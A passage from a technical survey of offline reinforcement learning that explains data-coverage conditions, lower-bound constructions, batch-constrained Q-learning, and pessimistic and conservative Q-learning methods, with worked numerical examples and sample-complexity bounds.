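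Over H steps the factor is m^(H/2). The only informative rewards come at the last step, where each ordinary state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with a mean of either 0 or m^(−H/2). The value of starting in the special state is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With eight features and ten steps, the two means differ by less than 0.001, and telling them apart takes on the order of 4¹⁰ samples, or about a million. At 20 steps it takes about a trillion.

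If Σ is positive definite, enough data determine the parameters. This does not limit how much the estimate at a missing pair magnifies errors at visited pairs, and bootstrapping compounds the effect. Wang and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the data distribution is close to that of the policy being evaluated. A form of completeness also removes it.

### Why covering every policy is not enough either

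In that example the special states have infinite coverage ratios, so it remains open whether covering every policy would be enough without completeness. Chen and Jiang conjectured that it would not, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved the conjecture. In the paper's example, C is at most 16, there are two actions, and F contains only two functions, one of which is the correct Q-function for every policy. Any algorithm still needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples to find a good policy, where S is the number of states.

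The learner makes one real decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, each of which goes to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. X pays 1 per step and Y pays 0. The remaining intermediate states are unreachable from the start. They go to a state Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. There are two possibilities:

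| | Share of states in the hidden group | α | β | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The data sample all intermediate states equally, including the unreachable ones. In both cases, one eighth of these samples lead to X, three eighths to Z and half to Y, so the learner can't tell the cases apart from the totals. It can identify some members of the hidden group from records of action 2, but to see where those states lead, it must find them again elsewhere in the data. Such repeats are rare when there are many states.

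The data don't include Z's reward. Coverage of all policies allows this because no policy can reach Z. Z's reward is 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so in this example full positivity with a reasonable share of the data for Z would quickly distinguish the two cases. The cube root of S grows slowly and is only 1,000 for a billion states, but the result still rules out any guarantee that depends only on C, F and the horizon.

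Foster and colleagues extend the result to data that actual policies produce, although the required number of samples may then be exponential in C or the horizon instead of growing with S. Complete trajectories can help more than separate transitions. Che reports a 2024 theorem by Tkachuk and others for linear features that represent every policy's Q-function. If the data consist of complete trajectories and cover all policies, on the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

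### Restricting the maximum to recorded actions

One remedy is to leave untried actions out of the target. For tables, Fujimoto and colleagues propose the update

Q(x,a) ← (1−α)Q(x,a) + α(r + γ max_(u: (y,u) in the data) Q(y,u)).

They prove that if transitions are deterministic and every recorded next state either ends the task or has a recorded action, this method converges to the values of the best policy that uses only recorded pairs. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the policy that collected the data. Like other methods that leave untried actions out of the maximum, this method misses better actions that are not in the data.

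The learned policy can still be much better than any recorded trajectory, because it can combine parts of different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory earns 5 on its first step and 0 on its second, another earns 0 and then 5, and both pass through the same middle state. With γ = 0.9, their returns are 5 and 4.5. The restricted update finds the policy that takes the better action at each step, which has a return of 9.5.

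The guarantee does not extend to stochastic problems, where a single lucky record can make a poor action look good and the restriction still allows that action. Requiring a minimum number of records reduces this risk but excludes more actions, some of which may be good.

When actions are continuous, the data almost never contain two records of exactly the same state. Fujimoto and colleagues' deep version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), therefore works with actions that resemble the recorded ones:

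1. A generative network learns to produce actions like those in the data for a given state.
2. At the next state y, it proposes n actions, and a second network adjusts each one by at most Φ to raise its estimated value.
3. Two Q-networks evaluate each proposal, and the algorithm combines their estimates with more weight on the lower one.
4. The highest combined value becomes the next value in the target.

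The learner imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with many proposals and a large Φ. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, although plain imitation did better on expert data. In one test, BCQ performed far better than the expert that supplied its data, which were only 100,000 transitions. That expert acted randomly 30 per cent of the time and added noise to its other actions. The theorem for tables does not cover the deep version, which also depends on how well the generative network has learned the data.

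### Lowering the value of poorly covered actions

The other remedy, known as pessimism, keeps every action in the maximum but subtracts a penalty U(x,a) that grows as records of the pair become scarce. For a table, the penalty is roughly c/√N(x,a), where N(x,a) is the number of records of the pair. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) describes its algorithm as an exploration method with the sign of the bonus reversed.

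Suppose one action has 10,000 records with an average reward of 1, another has four records with an average of 1.3, and the learner subtracts a penalty of 2/√N from each average, where N is the action's number of records. The penalised values are 0.98 and 0.3, so the learner picks the first action. That is sensible if the second average was high by luck, but if the second action really is worth 1.3, the learner has picked the worse action.

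To see what pessimism guarantees, let T̂ be the Bellman operator with averages from the records in place of true expectations, and let Q̂ solve Q̂ = T̂Q̂ − U. If U is at least as large as the error |T̂Q̂ − TQ̂| at every pair, then

TQ̂ − 2U ≤ Q̂ ≤ TQ̂.

The right-hand inequality implies that Q̂ never exceeds the true value of its own greedy policy. The left-hand one implies that, along the path of any other policy, Q̂ loses at most 2U per step. The learned policy's return therefore falls short of that other policy's by at most

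2 Σₜ γᵗ E[U(xₜ,aₜ)],

where the average follows the other policy's path. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this bound for the optimal policy. Pairs that the comparison policy does not visit make no difference to it, however poorly the data cover them.

The sample size in the economics survey follows from this bound. Of n records, about nμ(x,a) are of the pair (x,a). This is at least n·d(x,a)/C*, where d(x,a) is the discounted share of time the optimal policy spends at the pair. Substituting this into c/√N and summing over the S pairs that a deterministic optimal policy uses gives a loss of at most order √(SC*/n), ignoring horizon factors. Setting this equal to ε gives n proportional to SC*/ε².

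*Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies pessimism to Q-learning, without estimating transition probabilities. Under single-policy coverage, a version that also reduces the variance of the updates finds a near-optimal policy with close to the smallest possible number of samples. The estimates need not converge to Q*, because the algorithm deliberately keeps them low at poorly covered pairs.

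Counting records is impossible when states rarely repeat. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), builds the penalty into the training objective. As *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it out, each round minimises

α(E_ν[Q] − E_b[Q]) + ½E[(Q − target)²].

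Here α is the strength of the penalty, E_b averages over the actions in the data, and E_ν averages over actions from another distribution ν, such as the current policy. The first term pushes down the values of actions that ν favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. For a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(x,a) = average target − α(ν(a|x)/b(a|x) − 1).

If the data contain two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and ν is uniform, CQL lowers the rare action's value by 4α and raises the common one's by 0.44α, so the average under ν falls by 1.78α. CQL is conservative in this average sense. Under mild conditions and with a large enough α, it underestimates the value of the current policy, although some of its individual estimates may be too high.

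The main objection to both kinds of penalty is that they can be too strong. Sergey Levine and colleagues, in their review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), say that the conservative penalty tends to cause excessive underestimation. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated walking robots, and CQL performed worse as the share of random data grew. Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), warn that penalties on individual pairs can prevent a learner from finding good policies. They instead consider all the functions that fit the data and the Bellman equation, and apply pessimism only to the value of the initial state.

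### How weak the coverage condition can be

Chen and colleagues report that, in the tabular case, the minimum number of samples needed under single-policy coverage is known for every level of accuracy. With function approximation, the number of samples needed depends on what the functions can represent. Che describes a 2024 theorem by Golowich and Moitra showing that single-policy coverage is enough if linear features are complete and rewards are deterministic and linear in the features.

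Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, show that completeness is not enough for function classes in general. In their example, a set F of only four functions is complete and contains Q*, and the data cover the optimal policy well. Two first actions give average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 + Δ. The better one leads to a state B and the other to a state A, both through a large set of intermediate states. In both A and B, the data contain only one action, z, which gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. State A also has an untried action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of −2, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

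The optimal values of the two first actions differ only by Δ, because an optimal policy would take the right untried action in A. A learner that sticks to z loses about 1 if it starts with the wrong action. It can identify the right first action either by measuring the difference in reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by matching intermediate states across records, which takes about √S samples. For Δ = 0.01 and a large S, the learner needs about 10,000 samples to avoid a loss of 1. An almost perfect estimate of Q* is therefore not always enough to choose a good policy.

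The form of pessimism matters too. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, and the data leave two candidates for Q*, with action values (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51). A common method selects the candidate with the lowest optimal value, here the second, and acts greedily on it. It therefore takes the second action, which loses 1 if the first candidate is correct. Choosing the action with the best worst case gives the first action, which loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues develop a general rule from this second approach that needs only a set of candidates for Q*.

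Liu and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage and completeness become sufficient if the best action in every state beats the others by a clear margin. Another solution is to subtract a penalty from the return when the policy departs from a reference policy. The required number of samples then grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the earlier result is for the return without the penalty. Liu and colleagues also give the first sample-size guarantee for CQL with function approximation, again for the penalized return.
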